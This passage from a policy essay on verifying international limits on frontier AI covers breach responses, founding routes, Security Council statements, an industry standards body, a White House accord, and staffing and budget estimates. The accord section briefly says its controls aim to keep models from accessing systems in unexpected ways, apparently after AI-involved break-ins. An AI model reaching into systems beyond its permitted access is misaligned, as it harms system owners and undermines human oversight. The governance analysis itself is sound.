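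An imperfect check can still be informative. In the false-alarm example, 5% of all sites were in breach, but only about 0.6% of those that passed the check were. This applies only to the kind of breach the check can detect, and only at registered sites, so a government that hides its chips elsewhere would still pass.

Imperfect checks can also deter. The IAEA makes this case for its own safeguards, though deterrence is hard to prove because nobody can count the bombs that states decided not to build. The condition for it is simple enough. If the chance of being caught is *p*, cheating loses money on average when:

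p × penalty > (1 − p) × gain

In the earlier inspection example, each offender had about a 10% chance of being caught in a year. To deter them, the penalty would have to be more than nine times the gain. If the chance were 50%, the penalty would only have to exceed the gain. A weak check can therefore deter a company that wants to save a few million dollars on testing, but probably not a government that expects a secret model to give it a lasting military lead.

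Verification may not help at all in that last case. Daley concedes that a country expecting a lasting advantage from being first would have little reason to accept monitoring. Without even imperfect verification, countries less sure of winning have to rely on their own spies and guesses, which can give false assurance or cause needless panic.

### What can follow a breach, and who could do it

A verification body would control only the mildest responses itself. The times below are rough estimates.

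| Response | Who could impose it | Time to take effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction deadline, with extra inspections | The verification body | Days | A deliberate cheat gains time |
| Loss of certification | The certifier, or the verification body | Days to weeks | Matters only if customers or regulators require the certificate |
| Denial of market access | National regulators and the European Commission | Weeks to months | Does not reach military laboratories or companies that sell elsewhere |
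| Denial of chips or rented computing | Governments that control exports, such as the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands | Days for rented computing, months or years for chips | Chips already delivered keep working |
| Referral to other states | The body's council of governments | Months | Allies can protect the offender |

Most breaches will probably be mistakes, such as a late declaration or a filter that an engineer forgot to turn back on. For these, the body should set a deadline for correction, because a company that expects a severe penalty has a reason to hide its errors. The body should check for itself that the company has corrected the breach, and shorten the deadline if the breach is still doing harm. A second breach of the same kind should bring a heavier response, even if it is another mistake.

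Losing a certificate does a supplier little harm unless others attach consequences to it. A hospital group could refuse to buy uncertified models, or an insurer could refuse to cover them. Governments could go further and close their markets to them. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a supplier to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. If the supplier refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are a serious threat to a company with many European customers, as delisting from American exchanges was to Chinese companies.

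Denying chips would put pressure on developers that sell nothing abroad. It would work slowly, because a laboratory with 100,000 chips could finish many forbidden runs before it felt the shortage, and smugglers would replace some of the chips it was denied. Cutting off rented computing would work much faster. But both measures depend on a few governments, some of which might be protecting their own companies. Neither would do much to a country that makes its own chips, and China already makes some.

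If a supplier broke the rules without its government's knowledge, that government should have the first chance to act. The breach should count as the government's own only if the government ordered it, concealed it or failed to stop it by the deadline. This would give governments a reason to cooperate with the body against a domestic company.

The parties should also agree on the responses in advance, as Daley recommends, with a scale running from enhanced inspection to suspended market access. Some responses could be automatic. Under the 2015 Iran deal, UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended, so a veto could not prevent their return. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions came back the following month. But Russia and China refused to accept the result, and their veto of the expert panel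 a year later made the sanctions harder to monitor.

An automatic response to an AI breach would therefore work best if each government wrote it into its own law. For example, an exporter's licence to ship chips to an offender could lapse 14 days after a finding of breach unless the exporting government publicly decided to renew it. The offender's allies could still sell it chips, but they could not stop other countries from withholding theirs.

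The law should also state what a company must do for the response to end. A supplier that missed a test can run it. A developer with a forbidden model could be required to delete the weights, but inspectors can only confirm that it has wiped the copies they know about. They could instead require several years of extra inspections at the developer's sites, including tests for whether any model there descends from the forbidden one.

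## Setting up the body: powers, members, staff and money

Only governments can give inspectors a legal right to search a data centre. A company that invites inspectors in can also ask them to leave. There are at least six ways to found a verification body, which differ in who would have to admit inspectors. The speeds in the table are rough estimates.

| Route | Legal authority | Whom it binds | Speed | What it could check without the United States or China |
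|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN treaty organisation | A treaty that each member ratifies | Member states, and their companies through national law | 4 to 15 years | Sites in member states, and models on sale there |
| Club of willing states | A shorter treaty, or matching national laws | The same, in fewer countries | 1 to 4 years | The same, with more leverage if the club includes a large market |
| US-China arrangement | An agreement between two governments | Those two governments | Months, once both want it | Nothing |
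| Certification of national regulators | A treaty, plus import rules in national law | Member states' regulators | 2 to 5 years | Whether members' regulators do their job |
| Growth of the measurement network | Members' existing powers | Nobody | Months | Open-weight models, and whatever suppliers hand over |
| Industry self-regulation | Contracts between companies | Companies that join | Months | Companies that join, even if their governments stay out |

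### What each route involves

Treaty organisations have the firmest legal basis but take the longest to set up. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in December 1953, and the IAEA was established in July 1957. The Chemical Weapons Convention took more than a decade to negotiate and another four years to come into force. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, says many UN procedures date from the telegram era.

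Drafters can also delay a treaty by requiring particular states to ratify it. The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but it takes effect only after 44 named states ratify it, and neither the United States nor China has done so. In the meantime, a provisional organisation runs the treaty's sensors, which have detected all of North Korea's nuclear tests. The organisation has no right to send inspectors. An AI treaty should take effect once any 20 or 30 states have ratified it.

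A club could begin with governments that already agree. The Euratom treaty began with six members, and European officials have inspected civil nuclear plants across the continent under it since around 1960. If an AI club included the European Union, it could make inspection a condition of selling models to about 450 million people.

The best precedent for a US-China arrangement is the joint agency that Brazil and Argentina set up in 1991, after both had run secret nuclear programmes. Inspectors from each country check the other's plants. The IAEA then joined the arrangement, so other countries didn't have to take the two governments' word for the results. The American think tank IFP recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures.

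*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes certifying countries. Each government would regulate its own developers, and an international organisation would audit that regulation. Members would not export AI chips to uncertified countries or import products that relied on AI from them. Audits of national regulators have had consequences in aviation. In early 2015, the UN's aviation agency audited Thailand's regulator and found serious safety concerns. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines that March, and the agency publicly flagged Thailand in June. But the United States has no federal agency that licenses or routinely inspects frontier developers, so the international organisation would have no such regulator to audit there.

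The measurement network already has staff and a working relationship with suppliers. IFP wants countries with national AI institutes to build verification capacity together. The network could start on this at once, but it has no legal powers and China is not a member.

The best combination available is probably a club that certifies its members' regulators and a separate arrangement between the US and China. Either can be set up before the other.

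### The Security Council on 23 September 2026

France used its presidency of the Security Council in September to convene a meeting on AI and international security. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, and for a fast way to report and classify incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed common testing standards, verification systems for states, and narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, wanted a common definition of an AI incident.

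The United States opposed new global governance of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to "constrain it with new global governance structure" (ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). A year earlier, he had said, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" (Arms Control Association, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*).

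China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned countries against "banding together into a petty us-vs.-them clique" and urged them to promote open-source models instead. In July he had said China would work on AI governance through the UN, according to China Daily (2026). According to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), Russia's deputy ambassador wanted each state to decide its own controls and wanted international talks to proceed by consensus between governments. Consensus would give every participant, including Russia, a veto.

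These statements leave few options. The American objection applies to a UN organisation, and the Chinese objection applies to a club of American allies. Neither government ruled out a direct arrangement with the other.

France's foreign minister called for common rules within the UN. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to put control of AI at the centre of his country's G20 presidency in 2027 and to seek a single set of global standards. The G20 includes the United States, China, Russia and the EU, but it works by consensus. It has no inspectors or permanent secretariat, though it can create a body that does. When Britain last chaired the group, in 2009, leaders meeting in London set up the Financial Stability Board, a small office in Basel that coordinates financial rules and organises reviews of its members. The board has no founding treaty, but American and Chinese officials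 both take part. A similar office for AI could not enter a data centre, but it could agree on the definition Bengio wanted.

The United States and the EU both objected to a resolution on the UN's role in AI when a UN committee voted on it in November, which suggests that Britain will have trouble getting even that far.

### What staff and company leaders asked for

In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They argued that each company and country is under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and IFP later counted more than 1,300 in total. They took no position on when to slow down or which institution should verify it.

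Amodei was more specific in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals.
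3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible.

Anthropic committed to the first step, which led to METR's access in October. The second step would create roughly the kind of bloc Fu had in mind. Amodei says the steps need not come in strict order, so governments could begin talks with China before the democracies finish theirs.

Vadim Kozyulin, a scholar at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, thinks an IAEA for AI is unlikely. Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026) quotes him as calling verification of a comprehensive ban practically impossible. He says that advanced work may be secret, and that the technology has civilian and military uses, spreads quickly and can be part of many systems. He also expects the Pentagon's position to matter.

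Kozyulin's argument holds for a ban on using AI for some purpose, since nobody could inspect every computer that runs a model. It is much weaker against a limit on large training runs, which need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. It gets stronger as the computing needed to train a dangerous model falls.

### The industry's own regulator

Many American proposals start from FINRA, the organisation through which US brokers regulate themselves. The Cato Institute describes how people from the industry wrote rules, inspected firms and expelled offenders through FINRA and its predecessors, while a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervised these organisations and had final authority over important decisions.

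Thomas (2026) proposed applying the idea to AI in April 2026, and Google adopted the structure in June. In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for an industry-funded body under federal supervision. Fortune (2026) reports that the body's board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community.

The White House drafted an executive order, but the federal effort stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026). Officials told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times (2026).

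Altman told the Security Council that the most important decisions about AI "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). The next day, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies planned to go ahead with their safety group without government oversight. They hoped to launch the group, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

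The Standards Authority for Frontier AI would support outside testing before release, write rules for incident reports, work out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. 李 reports that the planners had not decided whether it should test models itself, since a US government centre already does some of that testing. They were considering former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and others for its leading posts, but had not yet approached all of them. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that the reports did not describe any enforcement powers.

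### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a voluntary accord. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire an independent external auditor, and have a board committee read the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". He also said that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the steps into law later.

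On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to handle the subject, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force* (2026). The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs it. It met the companies on 3 December, and the accord acquired its first dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

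- By 31 December 2026, each company forms an internal safety team, hires an external auditor and announces a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each has minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aims to have had an independent board committee review its compliance.

The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They are most likely a response to the summer's break-ins.

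These claims concern documents and procedures, so an outsider could check most of them, for example by asking to see the auditor's contract. But the companies have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, and possibly before the Standards Authority exists to accredit anyone. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing. An auditor could therefore be hired on time, work to the company's own standards, and never publish anything.

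In early December several of the companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, made further promises by signing the Dumfries House Principles, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The principles are ten commitments to a "human-centred approach" and followed a meeting with King Charles III.

### Can companies police themselves?

AI companies have the experts, and they can change a test in weeks. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) argues that frontier AI moves too fast for ordinary federal rulemaking. Self-regulation has also worked in at least one dangerous industry. American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations nine months after the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979. Its engineers inspect plants and give them confidential ratings, and a bad rating can raise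 a plant's insurance premium. Managers take the ratings seriously partly because a government regulator can shut their plants down.

That last condition is missing in AI. Lawfare points out that an earlier industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, lacks statutory authority, mandatory membership and government oversight. The Standards Authority, as reported, would have the same gaps. An AI company could leave the Authority and carry on training, whereas a broker expelled by FINRA can no longer deal with the public. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concludes that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight.

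Even FINRA's model can fail badly. Bernard Madoff, who confessed in December 2008 to a fraud of around $65 billion, had held senior posts at FINRA's predecessor, whose examiners had inspected his brokerage without detecting the fraud. The SEC also missed it, despite detailed tips from an outside analyst, so government supervision alone is not enough to prevent such failures.

The plan also raises a competition problem. The planners did not expect to evaluate Meta or many open-source developers in the first round but could apply the standards to them later, so three companies would be writing rules for rivals who had little part in drafting them. Much of what verification requires also does not exist. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised OpenAI's June proposal for federal rules for specifying how federal law would override state law in far more detail than the measurements,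 thresholds and assessors on which everything else depends.

Foreign governments have a further reason for doubt, because an American industry body gives them no right to see the evidence. The Authority could still help an international body by training auditors and writing test methods. The international body could accept those auditors' work after repeating a sample of it.

### Powers the founding text needs

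| Power | What the text should provide | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Access to any registered site within a fixed time, and to other places on stated grounds | The host negotiates each visit until the evidence has gone |
| Records | A list of records to keep, for how long, and a duty to produce them wherever they are stored | A supplier moves its logs to a country outside the agreement |
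| Testing | Agreed tests on the exact model in use, on versions without safeguards, and on unreleased models | Inspectors see only the public product |
| Immunity | No arrest, search or lawsuit over official work, unless the director-general lifts the protection | A state threatens an inspector with prosecution for taking trade secrets |
| Funding | Compulsory payments, fixed several years ahead | A large payer cuts the budget after an unwelcome finding |
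| Disputes | Arbitration with deadlines, while urgent inspection work continues | A company litigates until its logs expire |

The IAEA's standard agreement has a good rule on disputes. If the agency's board decides that an action is essential and urgent for verification, the state must take it without delay, even if the dispute has already gone to arbitration.

A treaty binds states, so each member also has to pass a law that makes its companies cooperate, and governments can use that law to weaken the treaty. The American law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and it forbids inspectors to send samples to a laboratory abroad. The convention contains neither exception. An AI agreement should require members to show the body their draft laws before they join, and to remove such exceptions.

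The founding conference also needs to be able to vote. The test-ban negotiators worked by consensus, so one state could block the text indefinitely. Australia got round this by taking the draft to the General Assembly, as the Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* recounts.

### How many people, and how much money

In the mid-2020s the IAEA spent roughly €160 million a year from its regular budget on safeguards, with about 900 staff, fewer than 300 of them inspectors. The chemical weapons organisation had about 500 staff and a budget of around €85 million. That is between €170,000 and €180,000 per staff member in each case, including travel and equipment.

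How many staff the body needs depends mostly on whether it keeps inspectors permanently at the largest sites. The estimate below assumes 40 inspections a year, each taking a team of six ten working days, and two inspectors present day and night at each of the 20 largest sites.

| Work | Basis | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Visiting inspectors | 2,400 days in the field, at 80 days per person | 30 |
| Resident inspectors | 40 posts, with five people to cover each post around the clock | 200 |
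| Model tests and instruments | Guess | 80 |
| Register and analysis | Guess | 50 |
| Incident team and duty desk | Guess | 40 |
| Security, law, translation and administration | Guess | 100 |
| Total | | 500 |

At €175,000 each, 500 people would cost €87.5 million a year. But good AI engineers earn far more than international civil servants. If 150 of the staff cost €500,000 each, that adds €49 million. Renting 1,000 chips for tests at €2.50 an hour adds another €22 million:

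87.5 + 49 + 22 ≈ €158 million a year

This estimate is close to what the IAEA spends on safeguards. It is also small by the industry's standards, since 100,000 AI chips at $30,000 each cost $3 billion. The estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. For example, replacing half the resident inspectors with cameras and meters would save €17.5 million, while chips in trusted data centres could cost much more than ordinary rented ones.

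Who pays affects how independent the body is. Under the UN's scale of contributions, the United States owes 22% and China about 20%. If a treaty body used that scale and both countries withheld their money, it would lose €66 million of its €158 million budget. The body could instead charge a levy on registered AI chips. At €10 a year per chip, 16 million chips would cover the whole budget. The PCAOB, the American audit regulator, similarly gets its money from fees that the law imposes on listed companies and brokers, so an audit firm can't reduce the regulator's funding by refusing to pay.

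### Inspectors who used to work for the inspected

Most people who know how to inspect a frontier developer work for one, or did until recently. The body can't avoid hiring them, so it needs rules on conflicts of interest. New staff should sell any shares or options in AI companies and take no part in inspecting their former employer for two years. They should also wait a year before joining a company they have inspected, because an inspector hoping for a job there has a reason to be lenient.

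The waiting year is fair only if the body pays for it. If 150 engineers stay for five years on average, 30 leave each year, and paying each of them €500,000 to wait would cost €15 million a year. That is expensive, but a reputation for going easy on future employers would probably hurt the body more.

The chemical weapons organisation normally limits service to seven years, which prevents staff from staying for life but has also made it lose experienced inspectors. A shorter term does less harm in AI, because technical knowledge goes out of date within a year or two. The body should exempt interviewers and investigators from the limit, because their skills stay useful for longer.

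### Countries without frontier labs

The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues for giving a leading role to states that have no frontier developers, because a country that hosts them might go easy on its own companies or use inspections to spy on their rivals. Australia has no such companies. It also has relevant experience, since it hosts 21 of the test-ban treaty's monitoring facilities, the third most of any country, and has an office that already deals with nuclear and chemical inspection.

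Lowy concedes that Beijing is unlikely to see an American ally as neutral. Australia's AI Safety Institute also has only A$29.9 million over four years, roughly €4 million a year, which is under 3% of the budget estimated above. Because Australia has no frontier lab, it has fewer people who know how such labs work.

No single country's inspectors will satisfy everybody, so mixed teams would work better. An inspection of a Chinese site might have a lead inspector from Brazil and engineers from Singapore and Kenya, and the same team could then inspect a site in California. Countries without labs could also host trials. Australia has 160 data centres and 90 more in development, and Lowy suggests voluntary pilots that build measuring equipment into new ones.

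### Open-weight models

Open-weight AI, the kind Fu prefers, is the hardest for the body to deal with. Once a developer has published a model's weights, no supplier can switch off the copies, report what users do with them or keep the filters on. A trillion-weight model at one byte per weight fits in the memory of about a dozen large chips, far too few for any register to cover. A modified copy also won't match the registered fingerprint.

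The body would therefore have to do most of its work before release. It could require the developer to register the model and let inspectors test it with the safeguards removed and after some extra training on dangerous material. If the model fails, the developer can still keep the weights private. After release, the body could only check the large companies that host the model for others and investigate incidents.

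This works only where the developer's government has joined. If China stayed out, a laboratory in Hangzhou could publish a model that no inspector had seen, and people in member states would download it within hours.

Open weights make some checks easier because anyone can test the model without asking the supplier. A laboratory in Nairobi can repeat a result from London. Open weights also give countries that can't afford American prices a capable model that no foreign company can cut off. A body that treated open release mainly as a threat would lose many of those governments and give the Chinese government an argument for not joining.

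### Why a poorer state would join

Most countries have no frontier developer to inspect and few large data centres. If they joined an inspectorate, they could end up paying dues to a body occupied mainly with disputes between the United States and China. The nuclear system addressed this problem by offering states help with peaceful nuclear technology in return for accepting inspection. The IAEA still collects more than €90 million a year for technical cooperation, including cancer treatment and crop research.

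An AI body could offer free evaluations. For example, a health ministry buying a model for its clinics could ask the body to test it in the local language. Poorer members should also have seats on the council and the right to request an investigation when an agent damages their systems. Training would cost relatively little, at €7.2 million a year for two officials from each of 60 countries at €60,000 each.

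Without benefits of this kind, many governments may prefer China's new cooperation organisation, which asks less of them.

### Starting small

Governments can begin before they choose the body's final form. The costs below use the same assumptions as the estimate for the full organisation.

| Stage | What the body does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Office, from 2027 | Publishes model claims and a common incident form, and checks the work of private auditors | Agreement among a dozen governments, a host country, about 30 staff and €5 million a year |
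| Inspections in willing states, from about 2029 | Keeps a register, inspects sites and suppliers, and leads investigations | National laws on entry and records, secure computers, about 150 staff and €45 million a year |
| US-China pilot, whenever both agree | Observes while each country inspects one of the other's data centres | Consent from both governments, and equipment that both have examined |
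| Full organisation | Runs all four functions, including challenge inspections | A treaty in force with the United States and China as members, about 500 staff and €158 million a year |

The office needs no new law, so Britain could propose it at the G20 or the measurement network could host it. It might start with the White House accord. If one or two of the six companies agreed, the office could read their auditors' contracts and reports in early 2027 and publish whether the auditors had enough access to support their conclusions.

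Moving to inspections is harder because parliaments have to pass laws and suppliers will lobby against them. The EU is the natural place to start because the Commission already has powers over models on the EU market. The Commission could appoint the body's staff as its outside experts while other members write their own laws.

In the US-China pilot, both governments should promise not to use what they learn at the sites as grounds for sanctions. Each could pick one of its less sensitive data centres, perhaps one that only serves customers, and the inspectors could spend three months measuring how often their instruments raise false alarms. If either government refuses, the body can keep inspecting in its member states, where it would see a good part of what American suppliers run abroad.
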